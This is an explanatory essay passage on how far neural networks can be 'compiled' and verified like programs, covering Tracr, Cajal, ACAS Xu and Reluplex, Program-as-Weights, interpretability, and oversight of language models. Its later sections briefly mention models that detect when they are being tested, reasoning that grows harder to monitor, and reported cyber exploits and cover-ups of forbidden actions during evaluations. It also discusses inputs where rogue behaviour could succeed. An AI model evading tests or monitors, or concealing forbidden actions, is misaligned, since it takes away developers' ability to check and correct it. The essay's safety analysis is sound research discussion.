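Underdetermination is a problem for networks trained on examples, but developers can also start from something more definite. Researchers have produced weights from short programs, a large table of right answers, and plain English descriptions. The compiler analogy is closest to literally true in these cases, though the guarantees vary widely.

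### From a short program to a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language that other researchers designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. RASP has two main kinds of instruction. An elementwise operation works on each position in a sequence separately. A select-aggregate operation picks out a set of positions and averages the values there. This program calculates, at every position, what share of the letters so far are x:

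```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable could take. It can do this because the user fixes the set of tokens and the maximum input length beforehand. Tracr then translates each operation separately, using parts that its developers designed by hand. Elementwise operations become layers of ordinary neurons, and select-aggregate operations become attention. Tracr arranges the parts in layers so that each part comes after those it depends on. It also gives every variable its own place in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position. For the program above, that list has 14 numbers: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for the answer. Finally, Tracr writes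 out the weight matrices.

Many of the parts are lookup tables. If a program compares two digits, one layer represents all 100 pairs and the next looks up the answer for each. The network handles every pair equally reliably because it didn't learn from a training set that could have left some out. Other parts are only approximate, including those for some numerical functions. Attention also can't give a position exactly zero weight, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100. A position that the program doesn't select then gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as much weight as one it does.

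Lindner and colleagues also tried to shrink compiled networks with gradient descent. They trained one matrix to shorten the list of numbers at each position and kept all the other weights fixed. The loss penalized differences from the original network in its answers and in the results of each layer. The network that computes the share of x's worked about as well with six numbers per position as with 14. A compressed network for sorting was almost perfectly accurate, but the results of its layers no longer closely matched the original's. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network had a separate slot for each possible position.

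That difference is harmless in itself, much like a compiler's choice of registers. But the network was correct by construction before training, and even this small, tightly restricted amount of training meant that it had to be tested, which is how it was found to be "almost perfectly accurate".

Tracr's main purpose is to test methods for reading trained networks, since researchers can compare what a method finds in a compiled network with the program it came from. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the RASP program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it generated were functionally equivalent to the originals. Because compiled weights are unusually tidy, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) translates Tracr's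 networks into versions whose weights look more like those learned by gradient descent.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. One reason is that RASP programs give definite answers, whereas language models give probabilities, though a later version of RASP might fix that. A more basic obstacle is that a compiler needs a source program. People train networks to recognise handwriting because nobody knows how to write a program that does it as well.

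### A compiler with a correctness theorem

In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) present a much smaller language, Cajal, and prove that its compiler preserves what programs do. As far as they know, this is the first such proof for a compiler that turns programs with discrete data, such as true and false, into neural networks.

Cajal compiles to linear neurons, which multiply and add but don't apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, so a layer of them multiplies its input by a matrix. The compiler represents true as the vector (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). Single numbers wouldn't work because a function would have to multiply both values by the same weight. If true were 2 and false were 5, a function that always returns true would need a weight w that makes 2w and 5w both equal to 2, and no such weight exists.

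A function becomes a matrix whose first column is the result for true and whose second column is the result for false. The function "if x then false else true" becomes

```
0  1
1  0
```

Multiplying by this matrix swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1), so true becomes false and false becomes true.

If true stands for 1 and false for 0, Cajal can also express a tiny version of the larger-of-two-digits function: "if x then (if y then true else true) else y". The inner condition looks pointless, but Cajal requires a program to use each variable exactly once, whichever branch it takes. If x is true, the result is true whatever y is, and if x is false, the result is y. These two functions of y have the matrices

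```
x is true:   1  1        x is false:   1  0
             0  0                      0  1
```

For x = (x₁, x₂), the compiled program multiplies the first matrix by x₁ and the second by x₂, adds the results, and applies the sum to y. When x is false and y is true, only the second matrix remains, and applying it to y gives (1, 0), which represents true. The program is also correct for the other three pairs.

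By the theorem, if a program with a true-or-false result evaluates to a certain value, the compiled neurons produce the vector for that value and not the other one. Like CompCert's proof for C, the theorem covers every program in the language. But the language is extremely narrow. It has true, false, conditions and functions, but no numbers. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues expect other finite types to be easy to add. Types with infinitely many values, such as the whole numbers, are much harder, because the compiler needs a separate dimension for every value. The matrices for functions that take other functions as inputs also grow quickly, since the size of a function's matrix is its input size times its output size.

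Cajal is meant for writing part of a network by hand and training the rest. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to return a 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. They compiled the condition and trained two other parts, one to recognise a 1 and one to draw it. An ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights, 627,200, mostly learned to return the same 1 for every input, while the partly compiled network learned to return images of a 1 almost unchanged.

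It was also easier to debug. When it failed on a 1 that looked rather like a 2, the researchers traced the error to the part that recognises images, much as a programmer finds the faulty line in a program. They fixed the problem by adding a penalty for such mistakes during training.

But the proof doesn't extend to the trained parts. It assumes that the compiled neurons receive vectors that the compiler could have produced, such as (1, 0), whereas a trained neuron might send them (1.3, 4.7). Velez-Ginorio and colleagues say that nobody can predict exactly how such a mixed network will learn, so they use experiments to find out.

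The idea of compiling to neurons is much older than Cajal. Frédéric Gruau and two colleagues published *A neural compiler* in 1995. More recent languages such as Scallop, TerpreT and Differentiable Forth also combine handwritten and learned parts. People have used them successfully on a wide range of problems, but Velez-Ginorio and colleagues found no correctness theorem for any of them.

### A table of advice in 45 networks

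Training has something like a source program when a network learns to imitate an existing program. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built it around a table that maps sensor measurements to turning advice. The table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to replace it, which take less than three megabytes in total.

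Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. It receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

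The table can supply the right answer for as many training examples as anyone wants, an advantage over most training. But it lists only separate points, and the networks also accept inputs between them, so a network that agreed with every entry could still give bad advice between two entries. The 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work can't rule this out either.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that takes a network and a stated property and searches for an input that violates the property. If the tool can show that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

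The nine-weight network for the larger of two digits shows how such a proof works. It computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). Suppose the property is that, for a and b between 0 and 9, the output is never less than either of them. Since b is never negative, the second neuron always returns b. The first neuron has two cases:

- If a ≥ b, the output is (a − b) + b = a.
- If a < b, the output is 0 + b = b.

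Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for every pair, including fractions. The faulty network also subtracts ReLU(b − a), so it always returns the first digit. In the second case its output is b − (b − a) = a, which is less than b. A verifier would report a violation for a pair such as 3 and 8, even though the network fits all 55 of its training examples.

With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. It uses the possible range of each neuron's input to settle some neurons immediately, as with ReLU(b) above. For the others, it starts with values that may break the ReLU rule and repeatedly repairs them. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete,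 so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Reluplex checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45 networks. Across the 171 combinations of property and network, it proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. For example, it proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. One property about distant, slow aircraft took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks.

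The counterexamples led to two responses. All but one concerned the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but people later decided this was acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. In Turner's terms, the property didn't really have authority over the networks. The remaining counterexample was an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. In that case the table did have authority, much as a source program does over its binary. Retraining would also mean rerunning the proofs about that network.

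So the proofs establish particular properties of the advice, but not that a network agrees with the table everywhere or that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on safe regions to address collision avoidance.

Rounding is another weakness. Reluplex itself uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on rounding error don't guarantee a correct result. Even a correct proof about real numbers might not hold for the network that runs on a computer, because the computer rounds its calculations. Cordeiro and colleagues report that other researchers found inputs for which certified properties fail because of rounding, and built networks with back doors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. One remedy is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers. To guard against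 mistakes in the verifier, some tools also produce a proof that a small, separate program can check.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 553 networks. A tool scores ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. ACAS Xu is still one of the tests, with time limits that average just under two minutes per question. Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network for its slowest multi-network property. The questions aren't all the same, but the limits suggest that the tools have become much faster.

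The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which also included VGG-16. The VGG-16 questions only concern robustness around particular pictures, and in the easiest kind only one pixel changes, so the network's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools can prove whatever people want to know about a network of that size.

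Architecture, as well as size, affects how hard a network is to verify. The team that proposed the competition's image-classifying transformers kept them to 68,000 to 76,000 weights because attention is harder to verify than ReLU. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the questions about them allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255.

Language models are far larger, and few of the properties people care about are ranges of numbers. The reports on both competitions describe neural network verification as an open problem. One entrant, NNV, has a statistical method that works better on large networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees, as a held-out test does.

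The tools can also be wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the work on vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months. That is an impressive result, and also a good reason to want proofs that a separate program can check.

### From a description to an adapter in seconds

For many everyday tasks, such as deciding which emails need attention now, people have neither a program nor a table of answers. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes an English description of such a task and produces a small file of weights for it. The paper calls the system a compiler and its output a "neural binary".

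The user separately installs one fixed language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, and each file adapts it to a single task. Most of the file is an adapter, a set of changes to the model's weights. Where the original model uses a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA. B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix W has a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 64 and A is 64 by 1,000, the adapter can change all of them with 128,000 numbers.

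Compiling a description takes three steps:

1. A language model with four billion weights rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples.
2. A second model of the same size reads both versions, and a small network turns its internal activity into a set of proportions.
3. The system mixes 64 ready-made matrices in those proportions to get each A, and does the same for each B:

A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₆₄A₆₄.

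This takes about 2.3 seconds and uses no gradient descent. At run time, the fixed model loads the adapter, reads the rewritten description followed by the user's input, and generates an answer.

The gradient descent happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write ten million examples, each with a description, an input and an output. They then trained the second model, the small network and the ready-made matrices to produce adapters that made the fixed model likely to give those outputs. The compiler is therefore itself a trained network, and there is no proof that it will translate a new description faithfully.

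Zhang and colleagues tested it on descriptions it hadn't seen in training. The small model's output exactly matched the expected one in 73.78% of cases, compared with 9.84% when they gave the same model only the description. A version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights scored 68.70% from the description alone, but another larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, scored 85.45%.

The advantage also disappeared on 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, where the small model scored 50.68% and the 32-billion-weight model scored 51.85%. Exact matching counts some acceptable answers as wrong, so the real success rates were probably higher. Even so, programmers would not accept a C compiler that failed nearly this often.

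A fairer comparison may be with ordinary code for the same tasks. Python functions that a language model wrote from the test descriptions gave the expected output 35.81% of the time. In a sample of 100 descriptions, the Python failed on all four test inputs for 33, and Program-as-Weights got 63.6% of those inputs right. For tasks like these, a program with exact rules can be less accurate than a neural network.

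Meaning can get lost at each stage. The description itself may be ambiguous. For example, "needs immediate attention" leaves unclear what to do with an invoice due next week. People who checked 100 of the test examples judged 98 of the descriptions unambiguous, but their own answers matched the expected output for only 92. The rewriting step may drop or add a condition, though it seems to help on average. On descriptions full of typos, the system scored 61.08% with rewriting and 56.62% without it. The mixing step can only produce adapters that the ready-made matrices allow. The adapted model may also misapply a description that survived the earlier stages intact.

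### Adding gradient descent to the build

Some of the same researchers then added training to the compilation itself. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, start with the adapter and the rewritten description from the fast compiler. Two larger "teacher" models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, read the user's description and write about 2,400 pairs of inputs and outputs. For the email task, one pair might match "Signature needed by EOD" with "immediate". The system discards replies in the wrong format. It then runs 100 steps of gradient descent on the adapter, with the loss

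−log p(y | x), added up over the examples,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the adapted model gives the teacher's output y for the input x. Training starts while the teachers are still writing, which saves time. The finished file works like one from the fast compiler, and the user no longer needs the teachers.

This is very close to the usual form of the compiler analogy, except that the user writes only the description and other models write the data. The teachers' examples may leave some cases undetermined, as the 55 digit pairs did. The model is still given the description, which may help with those cases, but the procedure doesn't guarantee the right answer.

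Deng and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches. A language model judged whether each answer was correct according to the description, so differences in formatting didn't count. With the slower method, the share of correct answers rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, and the time to compile rose from 3.5 seconds to 50.9.

The gain is large, but the fast compiler was already known to do badly on these tasks, so the gain on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the teachers and may share some of their mistakes, though its judgments matched the researchers' own labels on 97.7% of 128 answers.

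The choice of teacher affected accuracy considerably. In separate tests with the same number of examples, accuracy was 74.6% when GPT-5.4 mini wrote all of them and 85.1% when GPT-5.5 wrote a third. Increasing the number of examples from 2,400 to 7,200 raised accuracy by only three percentage points. The user's result therefore depends heavily on how the teachers understood the description.

Deng and colleagues warn that the adapter may inherit the teachers' errors. For applications that need guaranteed correctness, they advise developers to check each output or leave the critical decisions to ordinary deterministic code.

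One of their demonstrations follows this advice. A compiled function turns a request such as "jump twice, then dance" into a short program for an animated character, and ordinary code checks that program before running it. The function produced the right structure for 43 of 44 test requests. The check can reject an action that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that the character jumps once when the request was for two jumps. Ordinary code can completely check the output of a function that returns the larger of two digits, but anyone who can write that check can also write the function.

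### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest. The last two can change places, depending on the task.

| Case | How complete the specification is | Whether the weights preserve its meaning | How people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cajal | Complete: a program over true and false | Yes, until trained neurons supply the inputs | One proof for all programs |
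| Tracr | Complete: a RASP program with fixed tokens and maximum length | By design, with some approximation and no proof | Comparing the network's results with the program's |
| ACAS Xu | Nearly complete: a table of advice, plus ten stated properties | Many properties hold; agreement with the table is not exact | A separate proof or counterexample for each network and property |
| Compile by Training | Partial: an English description, with examples from other models | Often: 83.6% on tasks chosen for being hard | A language model judges a sample of answers |
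| Program-as-Weights | Partial: an English description | Often: 73.78% on test descriptions, 50.68% on users' own | Exact matches on a sample of answers |

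## Whether an unread network is governed as well as an unread binary

Most trained weights lack the human-readable text that comes with weights compiled from a program. Governing an artifact means deciding its behaviour in advance, checking it and correcting it. Governing a binary also requires trusting the translation from source. A network falls short of a binary on all four, by a different amount on each.

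### The four abilities compared

A programmer has a text that settles in advance what the program will do with each input, such as a call from a hidden number, and the developer of a language model does not. That is a difference in kind, but how much the text helps in practice is a matter of degree. Nobody can predict everything a large operating system will do by reading its source, and developers of language models correctly predict much of what their models will do.

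Trusting a compiler is also usually different in kind from trusting training. A compiler that mistranslates `>` breaks a rule of the language, but training that produces a network that returns 3 for 3 and 8 breaks no rule if the data didn't determine the answer for that pair. The difference becomes one of degree when a network learns to copy something that specifies nearly every answer, such as the table of advice behind ACAS Xu, because a mismatch is then the network's error.

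The difference between checking a network and checking a binary is one of degree. People can test both and sometimes prove things about them, but the proofs don't extend to large models, so developers rely heavily on monitoring those as they run. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government body that tests advanced AI, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Companies monitor ordinary software too, but they seldom need monitoring to find out what the program does.

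Both can also be corrected, but a program is much easier to correct than a network. A programmer can change one line and often see which other parts depend on it. A network's developer can add examples and train further, but this may change every weight, so the developer has to repeat the old tests. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network's learning rule, architecture and loss are far more useful for altering it later than its finished weights are.

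Direct edits to a network have a mixed record. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they could steer a model by adjusting individual neurons about as well as with methods that need training. But most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A programmer, by contrast, can remove a table of passwords from a binary by deleting it from the source and recompiling.

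### Lost source, searched code and a proved network

For most binaries the four abilities come together, so it is hard to tell whether they depend on the binary's history, in which people wrote a source program and a compiler translated it, or on the fact that people can check the binary now. Three unusual cases help to separate these two explanations.

Suppose a company runs its payroll on a binary from 1995 and loses the only copy of the source. The binary and its history haven't changed, and it still pays everyone correctly. But when a tax rule changes, nobody can look up where the program applies the old one, and if someone's pay looks odd, nobody can tell whether the programmer meant it. The company now governs the binary less well than before, so the binary's history alone can't have been enough to govern it that well. The size of the program matters too. If the company had lost the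 source of the larger-of-two-digits function, the loss would hardly matter, because anyone with a processor manual could work out what the eight bytes do.

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who likes to call AI systems grown, imagines that in 2012 people had found a binary with no known history on the internet, and that it could do what neural networks now do. He thinks everybody would have rushed to reverse-engineer it. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who uses the compiler analogy as reassurance. People are relaxed about unread binaries because somebody normally has the source.

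STOKE found its 11-instruction multiplication routine by random search, but a prover showed that it was equivalent to the original routine, so people can rely on it about as much as on the original. This case favours judging code by its checkability rather than its history. However, a proof of equivalence helps people govern an artifact only if they understand the original. If STOKE had produced faster code equivalent to the orphaned payroll binary, the proof would be just as strong, but the company would know no more about its payroll than before.

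A trained network can meet this condition. Take the small network that computes p × ReLU(a − b) + q × ReLU(b), and suppose gradient descent stopped slightly short of the ideal values, at p = 0.99 and q = 1.01. For digits there are two cases:

- If a ≥ b, the output is 0.99(a − b) + 1.01b = 0.99a + 0.02b, which is within 0.09 of a.
- If a < b, the output is 1.01b, which is within 0.09 of b.

The output, rounded to the nearest whole number, is therefore the larger digit for all 100 pairs. Once someone has proved this, people can trust the network's answers as much as those of the three-instruction binary, regardless of which pairs were in the training data or whether gradient descent, a compiler or a person picked the weights. The network is a little harder to change than the binary, because any further training requires a new proof.

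Governing an unread program or network depends on being able to check it against something people understand, and its history matters mainly when it supplies that thing. Compilation supplies it with very little effort, because it leaves a readable source program and good reason to think the binary agrees with it. Training leaves data and code, but these can't play the same role for inputs where the data don't settle the correct output.

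A proof made after training can still let a developer settle a network's behaviour beforehand, though indirectly. The developer can choose a property first and then release only networks that provably have it, much as STOKE kept only code that passed its prover. The main difficulty is that for most of the jobs people give to networks, nobody has a known function to compare them with.

### Decompiling a network

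Programmers who have a binary but no source use a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something like C. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, how it computes its outputs. If it succeeded, people could read what a network does even though nobody wrote it down first. In 2022, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matched the two kinds of work part by part:

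| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations, the numbers that neurons produce on a given input |
| Variable | A neuron, or a combination of neurons |

Olah uses the comparison to explain how people could understand a network without trying every input. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, but reverse engineers handle the same problem in ordinary programs because code is a short description of what a program does on every input. For example, three instructions are enough to find the larger of two numbers for any of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A network's weights are also a finite description, if people can learn to read it. Olah admits that the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, but points out that people have eventually understood very large binaries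 such as operating systems. He expects interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

On this comparison, the main task in reading a network is to work out what its variables represent. A line such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A decompiler can't restore the original names, so a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one holds. This is easy in the network for the larger digit, because one neuron holds the amount by which a exceeds b and the other holds b. In large networks, many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. Olah calls such neurons polysemantic and compares them to a strange memory layout in which each bit of a byte means something different.

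In one respect, the analogy makes interpretability look easier than it may be. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that training goes straight from a goal to weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A network may not match any readable program of moderate length, whereas a binary compiled from C certainly does. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect this. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store a great many separate facts about them. A complete decompilation of a language model might be perfectly accurate but much too long to read. People cope with long programs partly because the programmers divided them into named parts with documented purposes.

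*Reading Made-Up Minds* is more hopeful, arguing that people can understand weights they could never write, just as engineers use a decompiler when the source code is missing. It lists pieces that researchers have already recovered, including a circuit of two attention heads that copies and continues patterns, and a trace of a model choosing a rhyme several tokens before reaching it. Researchers can also make crude changes without retraining. When they turned up one internal feature in a version of Claude, it described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay compares this to patching a binary, and concludes that training is still the only practical way to build such behaviour but no longer the only way to adjust it.

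The distinction between authoring and understanding is sound, and the lost-source case supports it. But by the essay's own account, researchers mostly read activations rather than weights. That work is closer to using a debugger than to decompiling, because a debugger shows what is in memory while a program runs. A debugger can show exactly why a program gave a wrong answer, but a programmer needs the code to learn what the program would do with an input nobody has tried.

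### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined how much an explanation of a network's weights can guarantee. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

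The team reverse-engineered one network and then confirmed that the others work the same way. Each has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 43 counts about 40 times as much as a 40. The head then copies whatever dominates the average. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

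Researchers proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy using 102 strategies. The most obvious is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages. For example, the network must be right on the input 10, 40, 25, 30 if it is right on all the simpler inputs that keep the 40 and the final 30 and use at most one of the other two numbers, because attention only blends what the network would do on those. The proof therefore checks only the inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst about their order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A still shorter proof, of about 2²¹ operations, uses the whole explanation, including the fact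 that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, but guarantees only 70.2%.

The networks are nearly always right, so most of the missing 30 percentage points come from the proof. An explanation of a trained network leaves small errors, and a proof has to assume that they do as much harm as possible. When the team simplified several of the network's matrices at once, each error was small, but the worst combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. A decompiler doesn't leave these small errors, because an instruction either copies a register or doesn't.

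Among proofs of similar length, more accurate explanations led to better bounds, so the method at least provides a strict way to grade an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used it that way later in 2024, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, on networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. In both studies, checking every input was also feasible. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger networks may require replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates might be very useful, but they would lack the worst-case guarantee that makes a proof about a network comparable to a proof about a compiler.

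### What researchers could read by December 2026

If most neurons mix unrelated concepts in ways that can't be separated, none of this will get far with language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they don't. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and did some of the early research on neurons with Olah. Many researchers had concluded that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron, a theory called superposition. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape that both share.

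In the essay, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative halves of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mess comes from neurons branching out during training from what they first detected. One learned to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

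Two sets of experiments in November support at least part of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, mostly ones with some visible connection to the fact.

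Sceptics reply that reading individual neurons falls far short of reading the whole network. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because someone could know what nearly every variable in an operating system holds and still barely understand how the system works.

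The number of parts involved is also rising. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A LessWrong contributor asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) which texts Goodfire used, and wants to see the descriptions tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn on the spot. This is the right test for anyone who hopes to use interpretability as a decompiler, because a description that predicts a neuron only on ordinary text has the same limitation as a held-out test.

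The large laboratories have become less interested in complete decompilation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help with directly. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, used the example of a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. Simply subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another helped with this problem, and it did not require a near-complete account of the model's mechanisms.

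A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

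The most promising tools translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by a group at Anthropic, trains one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description kept most of the information, though people might still misread the words. The Jacobian lens is simpler and picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Anthropic has started to build such tools into its monitors for deployed models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

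These monitors help people check a network, and perhaps correct it, but only one run at a time. They are also better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may well show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". A programmer who reads all of a short C function and finds no back door knows that the source has none. Someone who finds nothing suspicious in the readable part of a network has learned much less, because the rest of it also affects the output.

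### Whether good steering is enough

Developers can fairly reply that they steer their models well enough for an enormous range of uses without reading them. Almost every conversation with a chatbot is a new input, since its exact text was never in the training data, and the model usually does roughly what its makers wanted. Developers decide a lot in advance through the examples and rewards they choose, and they also test widely. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes testing "under a broad range of circumstances". When something goes wrong, they train the model further and release a new version. A business that buys ordinary software has much the same means of control, because it normally gets no source code and relies on tests, monitoring and updates. If that business governs its software, it seems arbitrary to deny that developers govern their models.

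This is a strong argument against the idea that the results of training are unpredictable. Its weakness is that a new conversation can be the same as earlier ones in every way that matters. For instance, new tests drawn from the 55 digit pairs would never reveal that a network returns the first digit.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input dangerous if it puts an AI in a situation where rogue behaviour is a genuine option and could succeed. Developers can't safely test on such inputs, since a failed test might be the disaster they were trying to prevent. They have to test on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over to the dangerous ones, which come from a different distribution.

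Less serious surprises have already happened. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. These incidents show that training and testing had not settled how the models would behave. They are weak evidence about what a model would do if it could seize lasting control of something important, because seizing it would be a much bigger departure from the model's training.

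Programmers can't test everything either, as defenders of the analogy could point out. Nobody causes a reactor accident to test the software that shuts the reactor down. But Framatome's engineers can trace what that software will do with a given set of sensor readings from the diagram to the C code to the binary, even if no reactor has ever produced those readings. Although the diagram may be wrong and the sensors may fail, the engineers don't have to infer how the program will behave in an accident from how it behaves in normal operation.

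Developers of a language model have to extrapolate. This is acceptable when a mistake does little harm and they can fix it after someone complains, as in most current uses of these models. It is much harder to accept when they might be unable to correct the first serious mistake.
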